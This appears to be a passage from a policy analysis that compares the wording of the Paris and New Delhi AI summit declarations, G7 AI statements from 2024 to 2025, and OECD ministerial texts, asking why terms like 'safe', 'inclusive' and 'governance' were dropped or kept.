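The complaint about national security has some merit. A footnote in the EU's copy of the statement limits it to civil uses of AI, but a civilian chatbot can still help someone build a weapon, and the statement does not address that risk. Days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Britain does seem to have wanted more about security, though it may also have wanted to avoid differing from the Americans.

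### The New Delhi declaration

The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs has seven pillars, which the hosts called "chakras". They are human capital, access for social empowerment, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, the democratisation of AI resources, and economic growth and social good.

In the sections on these pillars, the signatories recognise that something is important and then usually "take note" of a voluntary scheme. In diplomatic usage, this means acknowledging that the scheme exists without promising to support it. The schemes include a charter on spreading access to basic AI resources, a collection of successful uses that others can copy, and guiding principles on retraining workers. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the New Delhi statement and once in the Paris statement, in the sentence about commitments from earlier summits.

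In the section on trustworthiness, titled "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" foundational to building trust and gaining the technology's benefits. They recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". They note that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects" remains important. A "Trusted AI Commons" is to collect tools, benchmarks and good practices for others to adapt.

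The words "safe", "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the declaration. Some news reports missed this. The Brussels Times reported that the signatories had called for "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI, but the declaration says "secure", not "safe". *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, a report carried by the Khaleej Times, described a cautious tone on safety risks ranging from surveillance to new pathogens, although the declaration mentions neither surveillance nor pathogens.

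On energy, the signatories recognise the "growing demands of AI on energy, infrastructure, and natural resources" and stress the importance of efficient systems. They link efficiency to affordability and do not mention the environment. On access, they write that AI can "uplift all sections of society" and that countries need affordable AI resources and internet connections. They do not use the words "inclusive", "equality", "gender" or "equitable". News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), a report from India's public broadcaster, described the benefits as "equitably shared", but the declaration's phrase is "shared by humanity".

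The declaration does not contain the word "governance" or mention the United Nations. The signatories call for international cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty". This wording allowed governments to describe the declaration very differently. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), published on 20 February, presents the endorsement as reaffirming the EU's commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". Kratsios gave his speech rejecting global AI governance the same day.

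Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that the American endorsement, after the refusal in Paris, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for work on AI safety, was more positive. The Brussels Times quoted him as saying that the commitments might not be entirely substantial but that making any at all mattered most.

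The list of signatories grew for several days after the summit. On 21 February it had 88: 86 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), the copy posted by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 89, with Bangladesh added. Costa Rica and Guatemala had raised the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), and the foreign ministry's list now has 92, with Colombia added. Every G7 member signed, as did China, Russia and Iran.

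As in Paris, officials had settled the wording before the leaders arrived. On 10 February, nine days before the leaders met, the EU circulated a version marked "revised" (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). It differs from the published declaration only in minor wording. The United States had probably had the text for more than a week when Kratsios spoke, so his attack on global governance was not a late change of mind about signing.

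### The two texts compared

| Theme | Paris, February 2025 (United States refused) | New Delhi, February 2026 (United States signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | "safe, secure and trustworthy"; "Trust and Safety" | "secure, trustworthy and robust"; no "safe" or "safety" |
| Sustainability | "sustainable for people and the planet"; an observatory on AI's energy impact | "energy efficient AI systems"; demands on "natural resources"; no "sustainable" |
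| Inclusion | "inclusive"; "gender equality"; "linguistic diversity" | "uplift all sections of society"; "affordability of and access to AI resources" |
| Governance | "coordination in international governance"; commitment to two UN bodies | "international cooperation", "while respecting national sovereignty"; no "governance" |
| Voluntariness | "voluntary" once, about commitments from earlier summits | "voluntary" ten times |

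### What could explain the change

The Paris and New Delhi statements are both non-binding, so legal status does little to explain why the United States refused the first and signed the second. The EU used the same procedure for non-binding instruments in both years, as the Council of the EU's note of 13 February 2026 on the New Delhi text shows. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation even while it rejects binding rules and new international bodies. The New Delhi text's repeated use of "voluntary" may well have reassured American officials, but the Paris text imposed no legal duties either.

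International governance more likely explains why Washington refused one statement and signed the other. The Paris signatories committed themselves to creating two UN bodies, while the New Delhi statement did not mention the UN. The official who had been at the Paris talks said the problem was multilateralism, and Kratsios's speeches give the same impression. But Washington endorsed "further international cooperation and multistakeholder engagement" in New Delhi, so it seems to have objected to international institutions, especially those of the UN, rather than to all international language.

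The administration accepted much of the subject matter on sustainability and inclusion once the vocabulary had changed. If it did insist in Paris that the statement not mention AI's environmental impact, it is surprising that it signed a sentence in New Delhi about AI's demands on natural resources. It may have done so because the New Delhi text treats energy as a problem of cost and supply, which also concerns the White House. The New Delhi declaration also promotes wider access to AI but leaves out gender. This supports the reports that particular words caused the trouble in Paris, and it fits the administration's wider campaign against those words.

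The case that "safe" was an obstacle is weaker. The word appears in the text that the United States refused and not in the one it signed. That fits an American objection, but the same is true of "inclusive", "sustainable" and "governance", and for those there are also reports that Washington objected. The administration also used "safe" at home. According to Brookings, White House budget office guidance from April 2025, two months after Paris, told federal agencies to prioritize AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". An American official might accept "safe" as a standard for government purchases and still dislike it in a statement that praises the Bletchley summit, but the two summits do not show that removing the word was a condition of the American signature.

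Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, saying it lacked clarity on global governance and had too little on national security. It then signed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention governance and has a section on secure AI but no reference to national security. A government could reasonably prefer silence on governance to a vague promise, and Britain may have expected less of the second text. But its signature makes the official explanation for Paris look incomplete, and is what one would expect if London had been reluctant to sign without Washington.

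We cannot tell from two cases which of these differences mattered, because they all occurred together and other circumstances changed too. At the time of the Paris summit, the administration was three weeks old and other governments had largely agreed on the text. Trump was also imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium that would affect the EU. By New Delhi, the administration had been in office for thirteen months and had a published AI strategy with a plan for exports. During that summit, the United States and India issued their own AI declaration, agreeing to an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to eNCA (2026). Kratsios had come to promote American AI exports and told his audience that the administration had repealed a rule that put India in a second tier of buyers. Refusing India's summit declaration in the same week would have been awkward,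 whatever its wording.

It is also unclear from the texts who removed the contested words. India had co-chaired the Paris summit and signed its statement, so it accepted "safe", "inclusive" and "gender equality" in 2025. Indian officials may have dropped them a year later because American negotiators asked, because they wanted American support and guessed what it would take, or because they cared more about access and growth. The 10 February version was already a revision, and comparing it with the version before might show which words negotiators had removed. Isolating the effect of "safe" would require a text that kept the word but left out the UN and the language of inclusion, and neither summit produced one.

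## The Kananaskis statement of June 2025, read word by word

The G7 leaders agreed a statement on AI at Kananaskis four months after the Paris summit and eight months before the one in New Delhi. They dropped "safe" from their standard description of AI but cited a UN agreement by name. Washington accepted both choices, since this was a consensus text. Isolating the effect of "safe" would have required nearly the opposite text, one that kept the word and cited no UN agreement.

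The summit produced no general communiqué. According to Global News' *G7 leaders agree on AI adoption, critical minerals, but not Ukraine* (2025), the leaders issued joint statements on individual subjects but could not agree on one about the war in Ukraine. Trump left a day early because of the conflict between Israel and Iran, but the AI statement was issued in the name of all the leaders. The format matters for climate. The AI section of the 2024 Apulia communiqué had little about climate either, but elsewhere in it the leaders promised action to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. None of the six joint statements from Kananaskis was about climate.

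Anyone counting words needs the full text, such as the PDF on the Japanese foreign ministry's website. The copy of the G7 statement on the University of Toronto's website lacks the bulleted lists, which contain most of the specific promises and the only use of the word "safe".

### What the leaders promised

The *G7 Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity*, dated 17 June 2025, opens with four paragraphs on the benefits of AI, the pressure it puts on energy supplies and the worries of developing countries. Four commitments follow, and an annex contains an AI Adoption Roadmap for small and medium-sized firms.

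The first commitment is to speed up the use of AI in government. Canada launched a "GovAI Grand Challenge" and offered to host "Rapid Solution Labs", where officials would look for ways around obstacles to using AI in public services. The members also promised to set up a G7 AI Network, which would plan how to scale up successful projects and compile a catalogue of open-source tools for members to share. They told ministers to explore investments, including in large language models.

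For small firms, the leaders promised to keep funding adoption programmes, including access to computing power, and to publish a common blueprint. They also promised to exchange AI specialists between countries and to develop tools that make businesses and customers more confident in AI. As part of the same commitment, they said they would carry out a 2024 action plan on AI at work, partly through a "voluntary compendium of best practices", and would encourage girls to study science and engineering.

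On energy, the governments agreed to support more efficient models and data centres and to use AI to run energy systems better. They told ministers to deliver a work plan before the end of the year. On developing countries, they promised to help close gaps in infrastructure and skills, invest in locally led projects and "voluntarily collaborate" with local universities on "mutually agreed terms". They named six existing initiatives for this work and promised no new sum of money.

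The annexed Roadmap has four headings: readiness, the blueprint, talent exchanges and trust. Under the first three, the leaders only "intend", "plan" or "expect" to do things, and the blueprint is to contain recommendations that governments "can choose to implement". They wrote "we will" about their own actions only under trust, where they promised to bring firms and standards bodies together, publish a toolkit, and raise awareness of the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code.

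In the statement and the Roadmap, the leaders made no requests of the companies that build AI, whereas the 2023 code listed eleven actions for developers. The leaders mainly addressed themselves and their ministers, and they wanted more people to use AI.

### The wording compared

The table compares the Kananaskis wording with that of the Apulia communiqué of June 2024, the last text on AI that G7 leaders agreed on before Trump's return.

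| Subject | Apulia, June 2024 | Kananaskis, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard phrase | "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" | "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI" |
| What policy should achieve | "maximizes benefits, and manages risks, in line with our shared democratic values" | "benefits people, mitigates negative externalities, and promotes our national security" |
| Governance | "approaches to AI governance that foster inclusion"; a "risk-based approach" | Neither "governance" nor "regulation" occurs |
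| Growth from small firms' use of AI | "inclusive economic growth" | "broad-based growth" |
| Work | "decent work and workers' rights"; "challenges and risks to our labor markets" | "decent work"; "challenges for our labour markets" |
| Data crossing borders | "while preserving governments' ability to address legitimate public interest" | No such proviso |
| Digital divides | "including the gender digital divide" | "in line with the United Nations Global Digital Compact" |
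| Hiroshima code | A framework "for monitoring" the code | "Raise awareness" of the framework |
| AI's energy use | No promise | "growing pressure on our energy grids"; "energy security, resilience and affordability" |

The loss of "safe" is the best-known change, but the leaders also dropped a more practical commitment and put nothing equivalent in its place. At Apulia they had promised to deepen coordination between their "institutes and offices focused on AI" to reach a "shared understanding of risk management". Those institutes plainly include the AI safety institutes that several members had set up to test advanced models.

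The term "national security" is new. In the older phrase, "secure" describes an AI system that is hard to attack or steal, while AI that "promotes our national security" benefits the state. The leaders used the term twice without naming a threat, so it is unclear whether they meant defending against weapons made with AI, making better weapons with it, or both.

The leaders also used the term "negative externalities" four times. Economists use it for costs that fall on people outside a transaction, such as the neighbours of a polluting factory. Taken literally, it covers the harm to job applicants rejected by biased hiring software, who had no part in its sale, but not the harm to a paying user who gets dangerous medical advice from a chatbot. An AI system that escaped its operator's control could cause a very large externality. The leaders probably did not intend such precision, and the vague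 term lets governments that care about emissions read them into the statement while others avoid mentioning them.

The year before, the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), agreed at Verona and Trento in March, had named specific risks of AI, including "social and economic inequalities, gender discrimination, bias, and disinformation". It also mentioned hate speech, privacy, intellectual property and the environment. The White House has since told NIST to remove several of these subjects from its guide to AI risk.

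The Verona declaration also shows that the new focus on adoption did not require new vocabulary. The ministers commissioned a report meant to promote "safe, secure, and trustworthy adoption" of AI by small firms. At Kananaskis, the leaders cited the finished report when they addressed the same subject, but they used a different phrase.

Some of the clearest edits are in sentences where the leaders restated their own earlier promises, where diplomats would normally have copied the old wording. They wrote that in 2024 "we committed" to help small firms adopt new technologies "to accelerate broad-based growth", but the 2024 wording was "inclusive economic growth". They also recalled their 2024 promise on decent work but left out its references to "workers' rights" and "risks".

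Of the words most often in dispute, "safe" appears once, in the title of the 2024 action plan on AI at work. "Sustainable" also appears once, in the name of the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, an Italian-backed platform that connects African innovators with partners in the G7. "Climate", "inclusive" and "gender" do not appear. "Risk" appears once, where the leaders acknowledged developing countries' concerns about "the risks of disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution", which are mostly about missing out on AI. Global News reported that the leaders had recognised the risk AI poses to jobs, business models and energy security, but the leaders wrote of "challenges" and "implications".

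The Kananaskis statement covers energy more fully than its predecessor. The leaders admitted that wider use of AI would strain grids and affect prices, and they promised to look for solutions that "preserve our natural resources". They treated the issue as a matter of supply and cost rather than environmental protection, but this was the first time they had made addressing AI's energy use a main commitment.

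The change in the standard phrase is less obvious in French and Japanese. The French text (G7, 2025) calls for "une IA sûre, responsable et de confiance", and "sûre" can mean either safe or secure. The Japanese translation of the 2023 leaders' statement (G7, 2023) renders "safe" as *anzen* and "secure" as *anshin*, a word closer to peace of mind. The Japanese version of the December 2025 ministerial declaration (G7, 2025) uses *anzen* for "secure", so someone comparing the two Japanese texts would conclude that the G7 had kept "safe" and dropped "secure". This may have made the change easier for the Japanese and French governments to accept, since their own publics would hardly notice it.

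### What survived

Human rights, privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability all remain, but they appear together only in the commitment on government use of AI. For small firms, the leaders mentioned only personal data and intellectual property. At Apulia, respect for human rights had applied to the whole digital transformation. The values kept at Kananaskis therefore limit what governments do with AI but place few limits on the AI that companies sell.

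The statement kept the aim of equal opportunity but changed the wording. The leaders wanted to encourage "girls, as well as members of communities left behind by globalization" to study technical subjects, and to increase "women's representation in the AI talent pool". In 2018, G7 leaders had written of "underrepresented populations and marginalized individuals". "Left behind by globalization" fits the language of Trump's rallies, and it describes a factory town in Ohio more readily than the older phrase does. The promise about women is about as strong as before, which again suggests that the objection was more to the vocabulary than to the aim.

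The most surprising thing to remain in the text is the reference to the Global Digital Compact. The United States had refused the Paris statement four months earlier, which included a commitment to the two UN bodies that came out of the Compact, yet it accepted a G7 text that mentioned the Compact with approval. The G7 leaders cited the Compact only in connection with digital divides and promised nothing about the two bodies. This is consistent with an American objection to a UN role in governing AI rather than to any mention of the UN.

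The leaders also kept the Hiroshima AI Process, mentioning it or its reporting framework five times. Its 2023 code called for developers of advanced systems to find and reduce dangers. The Kananaskis leaders valued the process's results mainly as a way "to foster trust" among the customers of small firms. Trump's government agreed to publicise the code only five weeks before the White House complained of vague international codes of conduct.

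Officials carried out the idea in the G7's *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*. It draws on an online workshop in July 2025 and a follow-up survey, which together had more than 260 participants from 26 countries. Small firms most often named three of the eleven Hiroshima principles as hard to apply: those on managing risk before deployment, monitoring for problems afterwards, and technical standards.

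The toolkit's advice is much simpler than the original principles. The 2023 version of the principle on managing risk calls for internal and external testing, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The toolkit advises small firms to think about what could go wrong before using an AI tool and, for riskier uses, to buy from a supplier who has already done the testing. For the principle on problems after deployment, it gives the example of a customer service chatbot that keeps giving wrong answers, and says the firm should work with the developer to fix it.

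This is sensible advice for most small firms, which do not build models and could not test one for dangerous abilities. A code written for frontier AI developers has to be adapted before small firms can use it. But the advice also moves the work from the companies that create the risk to their customers, and the leaders asked nothing new of those companies. The toolkit is still organised around risk and reprints the 2023 principles in full, so the word "safety" appears in an official G7 document of 2025 in wording from 2023.

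### The energy work plan

The G7 energy ministers met the leaders' deadline with an Energy and AI Work Plan dated 31 October 2025 (G7, 2025). In December, the G7 industry, digital and technology ministers agreed a declaration in Montréal (G7, 2025), along with the *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (G7, 2025). The table shows how often each word occurs in these texts, including plurals and compounds such as "risk-based".

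| Text | safe | risk | climate | sustainable | inclusive | gender | negative externalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apulia communiqué, section on AI and technology, June 2024 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Kananaskis statement and Roadmap, June 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Energy and AI Work Plan, October 2025 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Montréal declaration, December 2025 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
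| Montréal statement on the Blueprint, December 2025 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Work Plan is about powering data centres "reliably and cost-effectively". In eight numbered points, the ministers promised to share ways to balance supply and demand on the grid, map weak points in equipment supply, and explore using AI to shorten regulatory reviews of energy projects. They did not use the words "clean" or "emissions", and they named no fuel. They noted "the critical role of baseload and backup energy, including storage", a phrase that gas, nuclear and battery companies could all welcome.

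The ministers wanted "secure, reliable, durable, and affordable" energy for data centres. At Apulia, the leaders had asked for "affordable, reliable, sustainable, clean, and modern" energy for developing countries. "Durable" is an unusual word for an energy supply in English, but it is the ordinary French word for "sustainable", as in *développement durable*. This may be a coincidence, or it may be a compromise that let each side read the word as it wished.

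The ministers qualified promises five times by tying them to domestic priorities or international commitments, twice writing "applicable" international commitments. This wording lets the Europeans, Canada and Japan read the plan as subject to the Paris climate agreement, while the United States, which is leaving the agreement, can treat it as not applicable. The leaders had used similar wording at Kananaskis, where they wrote of "our respective national and international commitments".

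The text still covers the environment. The ministers agreed to identify voluntary schemes for measuring and reporting the energy and resources that AI uses, "including their externalities", and to share examples of recycling in data centres. They also planned to work, where appropriate, with the International Energy Agency's Energy and AI Observatory. This appears to be the observatory welcomed in the Paris statement. If so, the United States accepted a G7 plan to work with a project praised in a statement it had refused to sign.

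Risk comes up four times, always as a danger to energy systems or supply chains. The ministers mentioned cyberattacks, "malign actors", and the danger of "infiltration or influence" in data centres and their components. These match the security concerns in Vance's speech and the White House's plan. The ministers' "worker-first approach that does not replace workforces" is also very close to what Vance promised in Paris.

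The Work Plan also has the year's only new use of "safe" in these agreed texts. The ministers wanted to share early examples of AI in the energy industry "while ensuring their safe and responsible application" by utilities and their customers. Here "safe" has its ordinary meaning and applies to AI. The United States accepted this text eight months after Paris, which is hard to reconcile with an absolute American ban on the word. The setting may explain it, since safety in power stations is uncontroversial and "safe" here describes how companies use AI, not what kind of AI governments want.

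Canada, the host, used different language in its own press release about the same meeting. In *G7 ministers advance efforts on energy security and innovation* (2025), Natural Resources Canada listed climate change among the pressures on the energy system and promised to work for "prosperity, security and sustainability". Canada's environment and climate minister was one of the meeting's two hosts.

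### Montréal and the blueprint

The ministers in Montréal kept the leaders' phrase, "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI", and its list of aims. They added that AI should promote "economic and national security" and respect "applicable legal frameworks, including human rights". This moved human rights from the commitment on public services back to the general description of AI, though as part of the law that already applies in each country.

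The ministers also recognised a need to increase trust through "sector-specific and risk-based approaches". The phrase looks like a compromise, since American officials prefer rules for particular sectors and the EU built its AI Act around levels of risk. The leaders had left the idea out in June, and its return here is modest. The ministers also discussed competition in digital markets, including customers locked in to one supplier, which the Kananaskis text did not mention. On the Hiroshima code, they recognised that the reporting framework makes developers more accountable and encouraged the OECD to make the companies' reports easier to understand.

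A separate G7 (2025) document on how members were carrying out the Roadmap listed programmes country by country, in each government's own vocabulary. Japan named "ensuring safe and secure AI" as one of three pillars of its AI budget, and Britain listed £11 million for AI assurance, which means checking that systems work as their makers claim. The United States listed its AI Action Plan, its executive orders and the Genesis Mission, which will train AI models on federal scientific data. The American entry does not mention small firms, although the Roadmap is about them.

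The most useful comparison is between *The SME AI adoption blueprint*, a G7 guide for governments, and the ministers' statement that summarised and welcomed it. The Canadian presidency wrote the Blueprint with input from the other members. The British government's notice, *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2025), lists the declaration and the ministers' statement as the texts agreed in Montréal, but does not list the Blueprint.

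| Subject | Blueprint, by the Canadian presidency | Statement, by all the ministers |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when firms lack guidance | Use of AI "in unsafe or inappropriate ways" | Use of AI "in inappropriate ways" |
| The aim for the wider economy | "Dynamic and Inclusive AI Ecosystems" | "dynamic, self-sustaining, and resilient AI adoption ecosystems" |
| Open-source AI | "safe and responsible open-source ecosystems" | "responsibly managed and appropriately maintained" |
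| Poor data | May end up "amplifying bias" | "accuracy, reliability, confidentiality, and privacy are essential" |
| Harms | "mitigates risks and negative externalities" | "mitigating negative externalities" |

The ministers' statement summarizes the much longer Blueprint, which could explain why it omits the warning about bias. Length does not really explain why it also omits "unsafe or" from the sentence on guidance, since the two documents' sentences are nearly parallel and the cut saved only two words. The Blueprint's five principles include the leaders' phrase, "Secure, Responsible and Trustworthy AI", but Canadian officials used "safe" and "inclusive" where they wrote in their own words. ISED, the Canadian industry ministry that hosted the meeting, also listed "inclusive growth" among its themes, but the ministers did not use "inclusive" in the declaration.

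The same pattern appears in the Chair's Summary of the summit (G7, 2025). In it, Canada reported that leaders and their guests had discussed "sustainable and innovative solutions" on energy and "mitigating the impact on climate". It also mentioned "inclusive economic growth" and the advice of a council on gender equality. On AI, though, Canada repeated "secure, responsible and trustworthy". If the other members agreed to the summary, as Kirton reports, the United States tolerated "climate" and "inclusive" in an account of a discussion, while the joint statement on AI contained neither word.

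### What the comparison proves

The wording changed, and this is unlikely to be an accident because the leaders, the energy ministers and the industry ministers all used "negative externalities" and left out "climate", "inclusive" and "gender" within six months. The texts do not show who asked for the changes.

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the EU had all signed the Paris statement, which included "safe", "inclusive" and "gender equality". The United States and Britain had not, and Britain's stated complaints about Paris did not concern those words. This is some evidence that the United States wanted them left out, but a government can sign a text containing a word and still be content to lose it from the next one. The Canadian documents would also look the same whether American negotiators struck the words out or Canada left them out to avoid a quarrel.

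Canada also had its own reasons, independent of Washington, for much of what the leaders included. The OECD's *AI adoption by small and medium-sized enterprises*, a discussion paper that the Canadian presidency requested, describes faster adoption by small firms as one of the presidency's key priorities. Canada's own adoption rate may explain why. According to the G7 Blueprint, about 12% of Canadian firms used AI in 2025, against about 20% in Britain and 9% in the United States, although the national surveys differ in method.

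The energy passage may also have a source outside the G7 governments. According to its report *Canada 2025*, the International Energy Agency gave the Canadian government advice and analysis for that part of the AI statement. Grids, security of supply and affordability are the agency's usual subjects, so the leaders' emphasis on them need not have come from the White House.

None of this explains the changes to the 2024 pledges. A presidency that wanted to promote adoption could have repeated "inclusive economic growth". Somebody replaced "inclusive" with "broad-based" for a reason that does not appear in the finished text.

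## OECD ministerial statements without consensus, 2025 and 2026

The OECD's ministers met in Paris on 3 and 4 June 2025, two weeks before the Kananaskis summit, and did not issue a joint statement. Costa Rica, which chaired the meeting, published a chair's statement instead and kept "safety" in its paragraph on AI. Finland, which took the chair in June 2026, also issued its own statement, calling for a "safe, secure, trustworthy and human-centred ecosystem" for AI.

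All the G7 countries belong to the OECD, and their leaders had dropped "safe" at Kananaskis. The older wording may survive wherever the United States cannot veto it, but the OECD evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Trade and climate divided the members at least as much as AI did, and the 2025 meeting also adopted a consensus text on technology and climate after American negotiators had asked for only small changes.

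### Why the joint statements stopped

The annual Ministerial Council Meeting is the OECD's highest-level forum. Ministers issued joint statements in 2021, 2022 and 2024. The United States, under Biden, chaired the 2021 meeting, whose theme was "Shared Values: Building a Green and Inclusive Future" (Scoop, *OECD Ministerial Council Statement*, 2021). Italy chaired the 2022 meeting, whose theme included "a Sustainable Transition" (ECGnet, *OECD 2022 Ministerial Statement and Outcomes*, 2022). The OECD (2025) still uses the 2024 statement as a guide to members' priorities in its annual update on standards.

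Todaii News, a news site for learners of Japanese, reported that OECD members gave up on a joint ministerial statement in 2025 because of differences among them, including with the United States. It did not specify the disputed passages. It said the last such failure was in 2018, when the United States would not agree to passages on trade and climate change.

A similar dispute occurred in 2017. According to NewsClick's *The US at the OECD*, members could not reach consensus on trade, investment and climate change that June because American negotiators insisted on language the others would not accept.

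Trump's first administration supported the OECD AI Principles in 2019 despite both disputes. The United States was among 42 countries that approved them, according to *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* (Alexander, 2019), a US Commerce Department notice. Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology adviser, announced American support in Paris (Defense One, 2019). He has since become the second administration's main critic of international texts about AI risk. In 2018 and 2019, at least, one could not infer Washington's view of AI safety from a dispute over the general statement.

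OECD members had plenty to disagree about in 2025 besides AI. Only one of the fourteen paragraphs in the OECD's *Statement of the Chair of the 2025 MCM* (2025) deals with AI. In the others, Costa Rica, as chair, wanted the World Trade Organisation to remain at the core of the trading system, encouraged a move away from fossil fuels, praised the OECD's work on gender for its "intersectional approach", and supported the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The United States had already renounced those goals. Heartney, speaking for the American government, said that it "rejects and denounces" them, partly because of what they promote on gender and climate, according to Earth.org's article *US Exits Board of Hard-Fought Loss and Damage Fund*.

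An American delegation could have refused this text over several passages that come before the paragraph on AI. The draft that members discussed may have been milder, since a chair can write more freely once it no longer needs everyone's agreement, but it would still have had to cover trade during a tariff dispute.

The reasons for the lack of a joint statement in 2026 are less clear. Neither the OECD (2026) nor Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) explained it in their published accounts of the meeting. Finland had chosen industrial policy as the theme, which brought in subsidies, overcapacity and export restrictions, all contentious among the members. Finland may also have planned a chair's statement from the start, given Costa Rica's experience in 2025.

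### What the chairs wrote about AI

Costa Rica wrote that the OECD AI Principles and the Hiroshima AI Process were key to developing AI in a trustworthy and inclusive way, "ensuring safety, transparency, and accountability". Thirteen days later, the G7 leaders presented the Hiroshima process mainly as a way to build trust among the customers of small firms. Canada was a vice-chair of the Paris meeting and hosted the G7 summit at Kananaskis, so its officials presumably knew Costa Rica's wording when they finished the G7 text.

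Finland wrote four paragraphs on AI and other new technologies in the OECD's *Statement of the Chair of the 2026 MCM* (2026). It asked for "appropriate guardrails and human oversight" as AI changes work, and for governments to address gender gaps. Its phrase about a safe, secure and trustworthy ecosystem is very close to the G7's formula of 2023 and 2024, while the G7 texts of 2026 kept the Kananaskis phrase, "secure, responsible and trustworthy". However, the only risk Finland named in these paragraphs was technology leakage, a security concern that Washington shares.

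| Text | Who agreed to the wording | AI | Climate | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD chair's statement, 4 June 2025 | Costa Rica | "ensuring safety, transparency, and accountability" | "net zero by 2050" | "mainstreaming gender equality and inclusion" |
| OECD Recommendation on digital technologies, 4 June 2025 | OECD Council | Covers AI systems; no "safe" or "safety" | "greenhouse gas emissions" | No mention |
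| G7 Kananaskis statement, 17 June 2025 | All G7 leaders | "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI" | No mention | "women's representation in the AI talent pool" |
| OECD chair's statement, 4 June 2026 | Finland | "safe, secure, trustworthy and human-centred ecosystem" | "addressing climate change" | "addressing gender gaps" |

The contrast between the chairs' texts and the Kananaskis statement is consistent with American objections having kept "safe" out of the G7's standard phrase, but the texts also differed in authorship and scope. The OECD chairs, Costa Rica and Finland, are not G7 members and could take "safety" from the OECD's own AI Principles, which have included it since 2019. The Kananaskis leaders wrote mostly about small firms, while the OECD chairs were reviewing all of the organisation's work.

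The chairs also took some account of US positions. Costa Rica praised the OECD's climate work only for helping "members that are Parties to the Paris Agreement", which the United States was leaving. Finland mentioned climate change three times but left out the Paris Agreement, net zero, fossil fuels and the Sustainable Development Goals. It also devoted a paragraph to simplifying regulation, a cause the Trump administration supports. The theme of the meeting explains some of these choices.

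Climate language became weaker between the two chair's statements, although neither needed American approval, while the language on safe AI became, if anything, stronger. Finland may have cared more about AI than Costa Rica did. Or diplomats may have concluded that Washington minded "climate" much more than "safe", which would fit the administration's public record.

Ministers probably did not adopt the chair's statement from the June 2025 meeting, although the Austrian Foreign Ministry's *Vortrag an den Ministerrat* (2026), a report to the Austrian cabinet, lists it among the documents they adopted. Adoption would have meant that the United States agreed to the word "safety". The Austrian list also includes a progress report on development and a planning note for an AI toolkit, which ministers only noted, according to the OECD (2025). Costa Rica, the chair, also declares at the start of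 the statement that the document is its "sole responsibility".

### A consensus text that kept climate

The ministers adopted the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Digital Technologies and the Environment* (2025) on the day Costa Rica published its statement. Its adoption is the best evidence that American consent does not always remove the older wording.

The Recommendation defines digital technologies to include data centres and AI systems. Its preamble cites the Sustainable Development Goals and a human right to a clean environment. It asks governments to assess the effects of these technologies over their life cycle, including greenhouse gas emissions and the use of energy, water and rare earths. It also asks them to weigh environmental criteria when buying technology and to encourage companies to measure and periodically report their impact. The Recommendation is not binding,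 but it goes well beyond anything on the environment in the Kananaskis statement.

The Council of the European Union's *OECD Council Revised Recommendation on Digital Technologies and the Environment* (2025), a note on whether the EU should adhere, describes three changes that American officials requested to the draft recommendation. Two removed clauses that named particular policy instruments, and the third removed "no later than" from the deadline for the next review. The note calls the changes minor and concludes that they do not appear to alter the substance. References to climate change and emissions remained in the text.

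Members can abstain, so adoption alone does not prove that the United States supports this recommendation. The published text records no abstention. A government can negotiate a text and then abstain, but it has less reason to bargain over a review date if it plans to do so.

Washington accepted in the OECD what it resisted in the G7, perhaps partly because OECD recommendations are less visible. Few people outside the field read them, while every leader's name is on a G7 statement. Timing probably mattered too. The European Commission gave EU governments a version of the draft on 7 March 2025, only weeks after the new administration took office, so specialists had done most of the drafting before Trump's appointees could have paid it much attention.

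The American position may also have hardened. In May 2026, French officials told reporters that the United States would not commit to tackling the technology sector's environmental impact in a joint G7 declaration, according to E&E News' *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech*. The OECD had adopted a text on the same subject less than a year earlier.

The Recommendation provides evidence only about American resistance to climate language. It does not describe what kind of AI governments want, so American officials had no occasion to object to the word "safe".

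### The AI Principles and the rule of consensus

The OECD AI Principles have not changed since May 2024. They still include a principle headed "Robustness, security and safety", and they ask those who develop and operate AI to respect diversity and address misinformation. The White House wants the last two subjects removed from NIST's guide to AI risk. The published copy of the Principles contains no American reservation.

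The continued presence of "safe" in the OECD's Principles is weaker evidence of American approval than it seems. The Principles stay in force until the Council revises them, and under the consensus rule a government that wanted to delete the word would need the other members to agree. The G7 writes new statements every year, so one government can keep a word out by refusing to agree to it.

The next occasion to revise the Principles will be the OECD's report on how countries have carried them out, due by May 2029, five years after the last revision. Trump's term ends in January of that year. The Council could act sooner, as it did in November 2023 when it updated the definition of an AI system, but nobody can force a revision on the members.

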